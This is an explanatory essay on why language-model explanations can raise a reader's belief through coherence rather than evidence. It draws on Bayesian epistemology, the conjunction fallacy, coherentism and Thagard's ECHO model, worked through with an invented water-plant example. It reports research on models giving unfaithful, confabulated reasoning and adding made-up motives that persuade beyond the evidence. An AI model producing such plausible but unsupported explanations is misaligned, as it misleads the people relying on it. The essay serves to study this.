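# How generated explanations raise belief by adding coherence rather than evidence

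## What is the difference between making a claim fit and giving evidence for it?

Large language models are computer systems, trained on large amounts of text, that answer questions in prose. When a person asks whether something is true, a chatbot such as ChatGPT usually adds supporting details to its answer, and these tend to form an account in which one thing leads to another. A generated explanation is text from a language model that gives reasons why a claim or answer is true. Reading one may strengthen a person's belief in the claim. This is sometimes justified, because the person has learned something that bears on the claim. In other cases, the text has only arranged what the person already knew and filled the gaps with guesses.

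AI researchers use the word "explanation" in two ways. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use it for details that describe why an answer is correct, without assuming anything about how the model arrived at it. Other computer scientists use it for an account of the process that produced the answer. Such an account is faithful if it describes that process accurately. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation appears to people. The step-by-step reasoning that many models write out can be plausible without being faithful. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), it can present a valid path to a solution without being the computation that the model performed.

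Researchers disagree about how often models' explanations are unfaithful. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens the explanations to confabulation, the sincere invention of reasons, which psychologists have documented in healthy people as well as in patients with brain lesions. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of other models' wrong predictions about how the explaining models would behave. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to predict or audit a model, though resolving it would do little to show whether a model's claim is true. A model might pick an answer because the question resembled something in its training text, and then cite a sound experiment. The experiment would still be evidence, even though the explanation was unfaithful. And an explanation that faithfully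 described a bad guess would give nobody a reason to accept the guess.

### Credence, evidence and coherence

A person's credence in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules for credences that most Bayesian philosophers accept. The first is that a person's credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability. The second is that when people learn something new, they should drop the possibilities it rules out and scale up their credences in the rest, keeping the proportions between them the same.

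Evidence for a claim is an observation more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves credence unchanged. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The ratios for several observations multiply together if the observations are independent given the claim's truth or falsity, meaning that once a person knows whether the claim is true, learning one observation does not change the probability of another. Evidence can support a claim without making it likely. The entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a positive test for a rare disease,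 which raises the probability that the patient has the disease, though the patient may still very probably be healthy.

Coherence is how well a set of claims fit together, whether or not any of them is true. Philosophers have found it hard to define more exactly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson begins with A. C. Ewing, who in 1934 required that the claims be consistent and that each follow logically from the others taken together. Hardly any everyday set of beliefs would pass. C. I. Lewis asked in 1946 only that the others, taken together, make each claim more probable. Olsson's example has three claims: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of them follows from the rest, but the set is coherent in Lewis's sense. It would be just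 as coherent if John had spent the day in another country. (Bayesians also apply the word "coherent" to credences that obey the laws of probability, which is a separate matter.)

Much of the fit in a narrative comes from linking claims, which connect two facts but which neither fact establishes. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a police officer who was present when an attack began and was later reported dead. Readers can easily conclude that he was the first victim, though neither report gives the order of the deaths.

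### The water plant: an invented example

Suppose a town has installed water pipes with a new coating, and a resident wonders whether solvent from the coating is making people ill. Suppose also that headache visits to the town's doctors rose in April, the water plant's manager resigned in May, and the council postponed its June water report.

Before hearing these facts, the resident puts the claim at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. A rise in headache visits is, say, 1.5 times as likely if there is solvent in the water, since pollen or a virus could also cause one. Managers resign and councils miss dates for many reasons, so the resignation and the postponement each get a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the facts are independent given the claim's truth or falsity, the new odds are 1/19 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 0.096, and the resident's credence should be about 8.7%. The resident has some reason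 to worry more but should still think the claim is probably false.

The resident now asks a language model, which generates an explanation: the manager resigned because he knew about the solvent, and the council was hiding the results. Both claims are worded like reports, but nobody has observed what they describe. A letter in which the manager gave his reason would be strong evidence. The model has no such letter, only the resignation, which the resident had already counted.

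The resident had already counted the suspicion too. One reason to give the resignation a ratio above 1 is that a manager who knew of a danger might leave because of it. Raising credence again on reading "he knew" counts the resignation twice.

Suppose, generously, that each linking claim is 50% likely given everything that precedes it. The two right-hand columns then move apart.

| Added to the account | Credence in the solvent claim | Probability of the whole story |
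|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 5% |
| Headache visits rose | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| The manager resigned | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| The council postponed its report | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| "He resigned because he knew" | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| "The council was hiding the results" | 8.7% | 2.2% |

The 50% is generous. If ordinary resignations are equally common whether or not the solvent is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 implies that even when it is harmful, only about one resignation in eleven happens because the manager knew.

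The same three facts also fit a story with no solvent in it. A bad pollen season sent people to their doctors in April, the manager left in May for a better job, and the council then had nobody to sign the June report. This story is at least as coherent. Olsson calls the general problem the alternative systems objection. For any coherent set of beliefs, there may be equally coherent sets that contradict it, so we cannot tell from coherence alone which is true.

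Anyone can make a claim fit a fact by adding an assumption that, together with the claim, implies the fact. The assumption "if the claim is true, the fact occurs" is enough. This works for any claim and fact that do not contradict each other, leaving aside logical truths and falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this result as a problem for the old view that a hypothesis gains support whenever it implies something that turns out to be true. The Bayesian repair is to ask how probable the extra assumption is. "He resigned because he knew" is a more readable assumption of this sort, and it also needs its own probability.

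People can be justified in changing their minds without new observations, because they do not see every consequence of what they already know. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) reviews experiments in which students learned more when they explained material to themselves, without receiving any new information. General relativity drew support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. On one view, the support came from discovering that the theory implied the oddity. But Einstein took care to point out that he had added no special assumptions to get the result. A resident who had never connected the date of the new pipes with the date of the headaches could reasonably revise an estimate after someone pointed out the connection. The manager's motive is different, because the model supplied it to produce the connection.

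### Why a fuller story can seem more likely

The fall from 8.7% to 2.2% is an instance of the conjunction rule. The probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability of either one:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A is true) ≤ P(A)

A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, because A holds in every case where both hold. This is true whether or not A and B are independent, and people usually don't dispute the rule when it is stated.

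Adding a detail to a claim cannot make it more probable, but people sometimes judge that it does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, yet 85% of the students chose the second description. Some might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist". When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

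Linda's case depends on resemblance to a stereotype, so experiments in which the added detail supplied a cause or a motive are closer parallels to generated explanations. In one, a group of students ranked the likelihood of possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman, including that he had killed one of his employees. Another group saw the same list, except that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Without the motive, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict; with it, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman observed that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely on its own, and does not come to mind at once. Guilty knowledge as a motive for resigning seems to meet these conditions.

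A further experiment isolated the effect of the connection between two facts. Asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of respondents wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The researchers then changed the question so that the age described a second, unrelated man. This left the individual probabilities unchanged but removed the link between age and heart attack, and the error rate dropped to 29%.

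Professional experience did not give much protection either. In July 1982 a group of forecasters, most of them professional analysts, put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. A second group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension at 0.47% on average. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, on the website GreaterWrong, points out that misreading cannot explain this result, because each group saw only one statement and so had no reason to take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The comparison does not show which estimate was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who saw the short version failed to think of Poland and guessed too low. If so, the longer scenario partly corrected an oversight while adding an error of its own.

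The fallacy can be reduced. Tversky and Kahneman cut the error rate on a version of the heart-attack question from 65% to 25% by asking about numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. But a person reading an explanation rarely sees the bare claim beside the full story, and even more rarely sees both expressed as counts. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an attorney who fills in guesses about motive, thereby "improving its coherence, although such additions can only lower probability".

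### The thesis and its rivals

The claim to test is that a generated explanation raises a reader's credence by more than the evidence in the text warrants, because the text makes the facts fit. In the water-plant example, the evidence warrants a rise from 5% to about 9%. A resident who moves to 30% has gone well beyond that, but the fit may not be the cause, since at least two other accounts predict the same movement.

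One possible reason a generated explanation persuades is that it contains apparent facts. A reader may take "the council was hiding the results" as something the model found out, and apparent information of that kind would persuade just as well in a disordered list. If so, persuasion depends on claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in the text, and not on the story around them.

The other possibility is that the reader reasonably trusts the explainer. If the model endorses true claims of this sort four times as often as false ones, its endorsement is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the reader's credence should rise from 8.7% to about 28%. If this trust explains the rise in belief, a plain "yes" from the same model should raise credence nearly as much as the explanation does. Readers' trust may not be this well calibrated, though. Kim and colleagues note that people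 may judge a system trustworthy simply because it provides explanations.

Findings about reliance do not by themselves show which of these accounts is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) found evidence that narrative explanations increased people's reliance on an AI system's predictions, both when the predictions were right and when they were wrong. Fit, apparent facts and trust could each explain this increase. A sharper test would hold the facts and the source constant, vary only the links between the facts, label those links as conjecture, and ask people how likely they think the original claim is before and after they read the explanation.

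The conjunction experiments partly support the role of fit. The students ranked possibilities, including that the businessman had killed someone to silence a witness, and nobody told them that any of it had happened. They therefore had no apparent fact to absorb and no explainer to trust. The motive still made the killing look more likely, which favours fit as the explanation. But the students were rating the killing and the motive together. The experiment did not measure whether reading the motive makes a person more confident in the killing alone, and the thesis depends on that kind of change.

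## When should claims that fit together be believed more?

The fit between claims can be an excellent reason to believe them. Suppose three strangers separately tell the police that they saw John outside a bank on the morning of a robbery. Each saw him from across a wide street, and the police would not act on any one report alone. The three reports together are much harder to dismiss, because three people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance.

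C. I. Lewis built a theory of knowledge on cases like this in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that false witnesses have so many stories to choose from that independent ones will seldom choose the same one. He compared their agreement to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a huge collection. The philosopher Laurence BonJour took up the example in 1985 and concluded that when enough independent witnesses agree closely enough, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth.

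The arithmetic supports Lewis. If a claim starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a witness is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false, one report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. A second independent report with the same likelihood ratio raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. The last two columns of the table show what happens when the witnesses are worthless and when they copy each other.

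| Witnesses who agree | Independent, ratio 4 each | Independent, ratio 1 each | First has ratio 4, the others repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One | 31% | 10% | 31% |
| Two | 64% | 10% | 31% |
| Three | 88% | 10% | 31% |

### Credibility and independence

A witness with a likelihood ratio of 1 would be just as likely to name John if John had been at home. Lewis thought agreement between such witnesses gave no support to what they said. BonJour disagreed, and held that if the witnesses are independent, "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required."

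Probability theory supports Lewis. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so if each report has a ratio of 1, meaning it provides no evidence on its own, the combined ratio is also 1, however many witnesses there are and however closely they agree. Michael Huemer gave the first argument of this kind in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002.

Huemer later decided his refutation was mistaken. He now thinks the usual definitions of independence and of a worthless report are the wrong ones, and he has found others under which agreement can raise the probability of a claim even though each report is worthless in his new sense. Olsson replies that nobody has shown that agreement must have this effect under the new definitions, only that it can. The usual definition of independence has also long been used in philosophy and computer science.

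Agreement also loses its value when one witness copies another. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out that agreement has no effect on the probability of a story if the reporters have "fudged their story into agreement". A witness who repeats the first one's report would do so whether or not it was right, so the second report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A second witness who may have copied the first adds some evidence, but less than an independent witness would. Suppose each witness, left alone, would assert the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If there is a 50% chance that the second witness just repeats the first, then once the first has asserted the claim, the second will agree 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, and the two reports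 together raise credence from 10% to 40% instead of to 64%.

### A generated explanation has one author

The sentences of a generated explanation can support one another as closely as the reports of honest witnesses do, but they come from one author. A language model also uses the earlier sentences as input for each new one, so once a text has begun to argue for a claim, later sentences will tend to support it whether or not it is true. A fifth supporting sentence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 given the first four. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, note that several sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. If a model's endorsement of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 4, the whole explanation has a ratio of about 4. Asking the same model again is unlikely to add much, because the second answer will often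 repeat the first one's mistakes.

An explanation gives more reason for belief when it accurately reports several separate sources. If a model correctly summarises a hospital's records and a laboratory's test, the evidence comes from the hospital and the laboratory, whose reports may well be independent. The reader then has to judge how likely the model is to have misreported them.

Linking claims lack even this support. Olsson argues that philosophers commit what he calls the propositional fallacy when they apply coherence to statements that nobody has reported. Agreement among witnesses makes what they say more probable because their reports exist and need explaining. A linking claim that someone made up to explain those reports is not another report.

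In an example from Olsson's encyclopedia entry, Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before anyone speaks there is a 48% chance that Tweety is a bird that flies, a 50% chance that Tweety is some other animal that cannot fly, a 1% chance that Tweety is a penguin, and a 1% chance that Tweety is another flightless bird. Suppose also that the reports are independent and each has a ratio of 4.

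After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that they are both right is 7.5%. If a listener then guesses that Tweety is a penguin, the account that includes the penguin has a probability of 3.8%. But if a third person, Rick, independently reports that Tweety is a penguin, the probability of that account is 13.6%, and the probability that Jane and Carl are both right rises to 17%. The account has the same wording in both cases and fits together equally well. Like the listener's guess, a motive that a model adds to the water-plant story is not an independent report.

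### Why no measure of coherence tracks probability

Bovens and Hartmann proved that, even when sources are independent and each has some credibility, no ranking of sets of reports by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set is more probable, other things being equal. Their proof applies if coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

Their proof compares two sets of three claims. For each set, it uses the probabilities, before anyone reports anything, that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false.

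| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | None false, after reports with ratio 2 | None false, after reports with ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |
| Set B | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 15% | 65% |

Set A is more probable when the sources are poor, and Set B is more probable when they are good. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other will be more probable for some sources. Good sources are seldom both wrong, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in Set A. Poor sources are often both wrong, so the 70% chance that both claims in Set B are false counts heavily against it.

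Olsson reached a similar result for the simplest case, in which two independent witnesses say the same thing. In his model, a witness is either completely reliable or speaks at random, and the listener does not know which. The probability that a random witness asserts a claim equals the claim's prior probability, so two random witnesses rarely agree on an improbable claim. Agreement on an improbable claim is therefore stronger evidence for it, but the claim also starts from a lower probability.

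Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. If each has a 10% chance of being reliable, Olsson's formula gives a probability of 33% for a claim that started at 10% and 60% for one that started at 50%. If each has a 50% chance, the order reverses, to 93% and 90%. The theorem doesn't apply to a measure that gives every case of perfect agreement the same score, but such a score can't be used to decide which of the two claims to believe more.

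These theorems rule out a guarantee, but coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that the more coherent set of claims was usually the more probable one, for almost all the measures philosophers have seriously proposed. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks the truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is likely to be our best guide when more direct evidence is unavailable. Claims that contradict each other cannot all be true, so a reader can reasonably distrust an explanation that contradicts itself. The absence of contradictions is a much weaker reason to trust an explanation, especially when a single author could have removed them.

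Olsson doubts that Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which doesn't use probabilities, avoids the difficulty. Other philosophers think explanation is a special relation that deserves credit mere fit does not.

### Does explaining well earn extra credit?

Inference to the best explanation, a name Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965, means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, illustrate it with an anecdote about Isaac Newton. When a Dutch fleet attacked up the Thames in 1667, people in Cambridge could hear the guns. The sound was getting louder, so Newton inferred that the guns were coming nearer and announced that the Dutch had won.

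A Bayesian can accept this inference without any special rule, since approaching gunfire is more likely if the Dutch are winning. The dispute is about whether a hypothesis deserves more credence than this calculation gives it, as a reward for explaining well. *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation* compares Bayes' rule with a version of the practice that adds a bonus:

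new credence in H = (P(H) × P(E, if H is true) + bonus) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all the hypotheses)

H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and only the hypothesis that best explains E gets a bonus above zero. For example, a claim starts at 10% credence, and the witness asserts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The witness's assertion raises credence in the claim to 31% without a bonus and to 42% with a bonus of 0.05.

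Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that anyone who follows such a rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Before the witness speaks, the person will sell for $31 a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true and is called off if the witness stays silent. If the witness speaks, the person will think $42 is a fair price and buy the same bet back, losing $11. With a small side bet on whether the witness will speak, at odds the person thinks fair, the bookmaker can spread this loss over both outcomes, leaving the person just under $3 poorer whatever happens. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule would have priced the bet at $31 both times.

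Igor Douven replies that people who look ahead before betting can avoid the trap while still using the bonus. He adds that willingness to bet is a matter of how to act, and may have little to do with what it is reasonable to believe. He also cites simulations with a coin of unknown bias, in which a rule with a bonus usually gave a high probability to the true bias sooner than Bayes' rule did, often much sooner. Douven (2019) grants in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* that Bayes' rule was somewhat more accurate on average, but argues that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation.

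The advantage probably does not carry over to generated explanations. In the simulations, the coin was tossed repeatedly, so later tosses could correct an early mistake. A person who reads an explanation gets no such further data, and the model wrote the text to fit facts that were already known. Douven and Schupbach accept a similar limit, crediting an anonymous referee with the remark that conspiracy theorists see explanations everywhere and that such reasoning is likely to hamper them.

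William Roche and Elliott Sober attack the bonus more directly in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*. They argue that once a person knows an observation and has worked out how probable it makes a hypothesis, learning that the hypothesis would explain the observation does not change that probability.

Their example is smoking. Suppose records show that 60% (an invented figure) of people who get lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes by then. If a new patient has lung cancer, the probability that he was a heavy smoker is 60%. It remains 60% if we learn that smoking causes lung cancer, so that heavy smoking would explain the illness. It would also have been 60% if the statistician R. A. Fisher had been right that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, in which case the smoking would explain nothing.

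The example depends on someone having counted how often two things occur together. When no one has, learning that one causes the other is a way to find out that they tend to occur together, and this should change a person's estimates. Roche and Sober can answer that the estimates then change because of the probabilities, and that a good explanation still adds no support beyond them.

Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, maintains that Roche and Sober's argument fails and that explanation has a special role in supporting hypotheses. Roche and Sober have answered earlier criticisms by Lange and defended two stronger versions of their thesis. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that an explanation can make a credence more resilient. Two people may both give a claim 70% credence, but the one who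 knows why it would be true may have reason to change that credence less when new evidence arrives. Roche and Sober's equation would still hold, since neither credence has risen.

Peter Lipton tried to reconcile the two sides. He distinguished an explanation's loveliness, meaning how much understanding it would provide if true, from its likeliness, and suggested that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. On this view, good explanations help people estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, but they get no extra probability beyond what the rule gives.

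A case that Lombrozo describes shows how simplicity can be a guide to what is probable. Cheryl has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. She might be pregnant, or she might have a stomach virus, have stopped exercising and have glandular fever. If each of these four causes has an independent probability of 5%, pregnancy is 400 times as probable as all three of the others occurring together. The simpler explanation is more likely here because the probabilities of the three separate causes have to be multiplied.

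Simplicity can also matter because a hypothesis flexible enough to fit many different outcomes has to spread its probability across them, and so gains little from the one that occurs. Stories about hidden motives are often this flexible. Lange's *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"* argues against one common strategy, based on loveliness, for fitting inference to the best explanation into a Bayesian framework. Lipton's suggestion is still useful to someone reading a generated explanation, because it gives them a reason to ask whether the features that make the explanation attractive also make it more probable.

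### How people weigh explanations

Douven and Schupbach found signs that people give extra credence to good explanations, whether or not they should. They reanalysed an experiment in which Schupbach had interviewed 26 people one at a time. Each participant saw two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participant rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and said how likely it was that the balls were coming from urn A.

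A black first ball is twice as likely from urn A, so credence in urn A should rise from 50% to 67%. Correct probabilities calculated this way accounted for 83% of the variation in the participants' credences. Adding the participants' ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90%, a far larger improvement than the extra predictors alone would produce. A companion paper by Douven and Schupbach, *The role of explanatory considerations in updating*, reports three experiments that support the same conclusion.

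The result does not establish that the ratings influenced the credences. Each person gave both at nearly the same time, and someone who overreacted to a run of black balls would overrate urn A on every question. Douven and Schupbach also replaced the ratings with measures of explanatory power calculated from the objective probabilities, which removes this problem. The best of these versions accounted for 86% of the variation. But such a measure might improve the prediction only because people's credences do not rise in a straight line with the correct ones.

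Urns are also an unusually favourable setting, because an explanation's quality there depends on little except the colours of the balls. In *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015) gave 237 people short reports of fictitious studies, such as one linking coffee to high blood pressure. Some reports described a large difference between groups (48% against 13%, for example) and others a small one (25% against 22%). Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each hypothesis was plausible, causal, well supported and a good explanation.

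The size of the difference had almost no effect, with credible hypotheses averaging 5.08 when it was large and 5.03 when it was small. The wording mattered more. Credible hypotheses averaged 5.32 when the report used "causes" and 4.74 when it used "is associated with". In Colombo and colleagues' second experiment, which included a problem with two urns, the statistics strongly affected ratings of explanatory power. People therefore seem to judge explanations by the probabilities when the alternatives are few and clearly stated. Generated explanations usually deal with open questions, where causal wording and prior plausibility had more influence than the data.

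### Seeing a connection among known facts

An explanation can rightly raise someone's confidence in a claim without reporting a new observation, as when someone points out to the resident that the headaches began after the new pipes went in. A simpler case shows how large the rise can be. Suppose a woman had two rashes last year and wore a borrowed wool coat on about one day in ten. She remembers all the dates but has never compared them, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that the coat causes her rashes. Then someone points out that each rash began the day after she wore the coat.

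Suppose that if the coat causes the rashes, each one is certain to begin the day after she wears it, and that if it doesn't, the chance that both would begin on such days is 1 in 100. The match then has a likelihood ratio of 100, so her credence that the coat is the cause should rise from 2% to about 67%, even though she has observed nothing new. But the rise depends on her having heard about the other candidates. If a new shampoo, equally suspect and used equally rarely, also fits both dates, her credence that the coat is the cause should be only about 40%.

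Bayesian theory has trouble describing her change of mind because it normally assumes that people already see everything that follows from what they know. Roche and Sober acknowledge this, and agree that someone who discovers that a known fact logically implies a hypothesis should become more confident in the hypothesis, even though a standard probability calculation would already include the implication.

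The coat example also shows how unification, the bringing of separate facts under one hypothesis, can support that hypothesis. The woman can't learn whether the coat causes her rashes from the dates of the rashes alone, or from the dates she wore it alone, but together they are strong evidence. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold has argued that a hypothesis unifies two facts when assuming it makes one fact more informative about the other, and that this adds to the support the facts give it. The coat hypothesis does this, since anyone who accepts it can use the dates of the rashes to work out when she wore the coat. Lydia McGrew similarly proposes that philosophers focus more on how well pieces of evidence jointly support a hypothesis, and less on how well the contents of reports fit one another. Neither proposal requires giving a hypothesis extra credence for explaining the facts well, because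 Bayes' rule already gives the right credence once the facts are considered together.

The dates connected the coat to the rashes before anyone mentioned it. The woman can check the connection against a calendar, and if the dates had been different, there would have been no match. But comparing the resignation with the postponed report in the water-plant story would not reveal the manager's motive, and if he had stayed in his job, a model could have written that he stayed to keep the secret.

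## How does the theory of explanatory coherence predict that an explanation changes belief?

A motive that a language model has made up gives the resident no good reason to worry more about the water, but it may still make the resident worry more. The theory of explanatory coherence, which the philosopher Paul Thagard published in *Explanatory coherence* (1989), predicts this effect. It describes how people accept and reject hypotheses in science and everyday life, without using probabilities. A claim gains acceptance mainly by explaining, or helping to explain, other claims, and it loses acceptance when a competing claim does better.

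### The principles

Thagard's original theory had seven principles. They cover when two propositions cohere and when they "incohere", meaning that they resist holding together.

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P. The same goes for incoherence. |
| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains. Hypotheses that jointly explain something also cohere with one another. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these ties are. |
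| Analogy | If two similar hypotheses explain two similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other, and so do the facts. |
| Data priority | A report of an observation is acceptable to some degree on its own. |
| Contradiction | Propositions that contradict each other incohere. |
| Acceptability | How acceptable a proposition is depends on how well it coheres with the others. A hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant observations loses acceptability if many of the rest have no explanation. |
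| System coherence | The coherence of a whole set of propositions depends on the ties between pairs of them. |

The prediction comes mainly from the principle of explanation, under which a claim coheres with what it explains. If solvent in the water explains the headaches, the two claims cohere. Solvent explains the manager's resignation only with the further assumption that he knew about it. The solvent claim, the assumption and the resignation then all cohere with one another, but each tie is half as strong as the one between the solvent and the headaches. Thagard intended this weakening to capture scientists' distrust of theories that need many special assumptions.

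Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, revised the list of principles. He dropped system coherence because it did little to clarify actual cases, and he added a principle of competition. Two hypotheses that explain the same fact now incohere unless one helps explain the other or they jointly explain something. For example, scientists generally treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations of the dinosaurs' extinction, although both could have contributed.

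### How ECHO works

ECHO is the computer program in which Thagard implemented the theory. The user tells it which hypotheses explain which propositions, which propositions contradict each other, and which ones report observations. The program then does the following:

1. It creates a unit for each proposition. Each unit has an activation between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance), which usually starts at 0.
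2. It places a positive link, normally with a weight of 0.04, between a hypothesis and what it explains. When an explanation needs two hypotheses, it links all three propositions to one another with half that weight.
3. It places a negative link, normally −0.06, between propositions that contradict each other or compete.
4. It links every observation to a special unit whose activation is always 1. All the activation in the network comes from this unit.
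5. It recalculates all the activations repeatedly until they stop changing.

To update a unit, ECHO first works out its net input: the weight of each link times the activation of the unit at the other end, added up over all its links. If a is the unit's activation and d is a decay rate, normally 0.05, the new activation is:

a × (1 − d) + net × (1 − a), if net is above 0

a × (1 − d) + net × (a + 1), otherwise

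Decay pulls the activation towards 0, while a positive net input pushes it towards 1. The unit settles when the two balance, that is, when d × a = net × (1 − a). This gives the resting value of a supported hypothesis:

a = net ÷ (d + net)

Thagard chose the standard weights by experiment, running most of his major examples 1,000 times with different settings. The program performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones.

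### The water plant in ECHO

Suppose the resident knows all three facts about the town but connects the solvent only with the headaches. If we hold each observation's activation at 0.7 to keep the arithmetic simple, the solvent claim has a net input of 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028, and its activation settles at 0.028 ÷ 0.078, or 0.36.

The resident now reads in a language model's answer that the solvent also explains the resignation and the postponed report. The claim's net input triples to 0.084, although no observation has changed. Starting from 0, its activation climbs to 0.08, 0.16 and 0.22 in the first three cycles, and after about 30 it is within 0.01 of its resting value of 0.63. If each of the two new links has half the normal weight, because each explanation needs an extra assumption, the activation settles at 0.53.

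| What the network contains | Solvent claim settles at |
|---|---|
| Solvent explains the headaches only | 0.36 |
| Solvent explains all three facts | 0.63 |
| The same, with two links halved | 0.53 |
| The same, with the two assumptions as units of their own | 0.58 |
| Solvent explains all three facts, and so does one rival | 0.52 |
| Solvent explains all three facts, and three rivals explain one each | 0.71 |

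The table is useful only for the direction and order of its figures, because they are not credences. Thagard suggests that, in the simplest case, adding 1 to an activation and dividing by 2 gives something like a probability. But this would put a claim with no support at all at 50%, while the resident started at 5%.

Holding the observations at 0.7 is also a simplification, because in ECHO their activations change too. If each observation has a link of 0.04 to the special unit, the first two results become 0.29 and 0.57. Because links work in both directions, the observations also rise, from 0.44 with no explanation to 0.56 when the solvent claim explains all three. The theory therefore predicts that an explanation will make people surer of both the hypothesis and the facts it explains.

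The 0.53 leaves out the assumptions. ECHO would give "the manager knew" and "the council was hiding the results" their own units, with links of 0.02 to the solvent claim. Each settles at 0.34, which counts as acceptance, and together they raise the solvent claim to 0.58. The assumptions therefore support the solvent claim in ECHO even though nobody has observed what they describe, whereas they gave it no support in the probability calculation.

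If the resident mistakes "the council was hiding the results" for a finding, it becomes a fourth observation that the solvent explains, and the solvent claim rises from 0.63 to 0.69. ECHO can therefore represent both the effect of fit and the rival account, in which apparent facts persuade people.

A rival explanation can lower belief in the solvent claim. Suppose it occurs to the resident that a flu outbreak might have given people headaches, led the sick manager to resign and left the council too short of staff to finish its report. Flu explains the same three facts and competes with the solvent claim, so each lowers the other from 0.63 to 0.52. A rival with a stronger case would lower the solvent claim further.

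In a more realistic alternative, three unrelated causes each explain one fact: pollen, a better job and a missed deadline. The solvent claim easily beats each rival because it draws support from all three observations. The rivals' activations fall below 0, so their negative links to the solvent claim add to its input. Its activation ends at 0.71, higher than it would be with no rivals. Yet the solvent claim is still probably false, largely because ordinary causes like these are so common.

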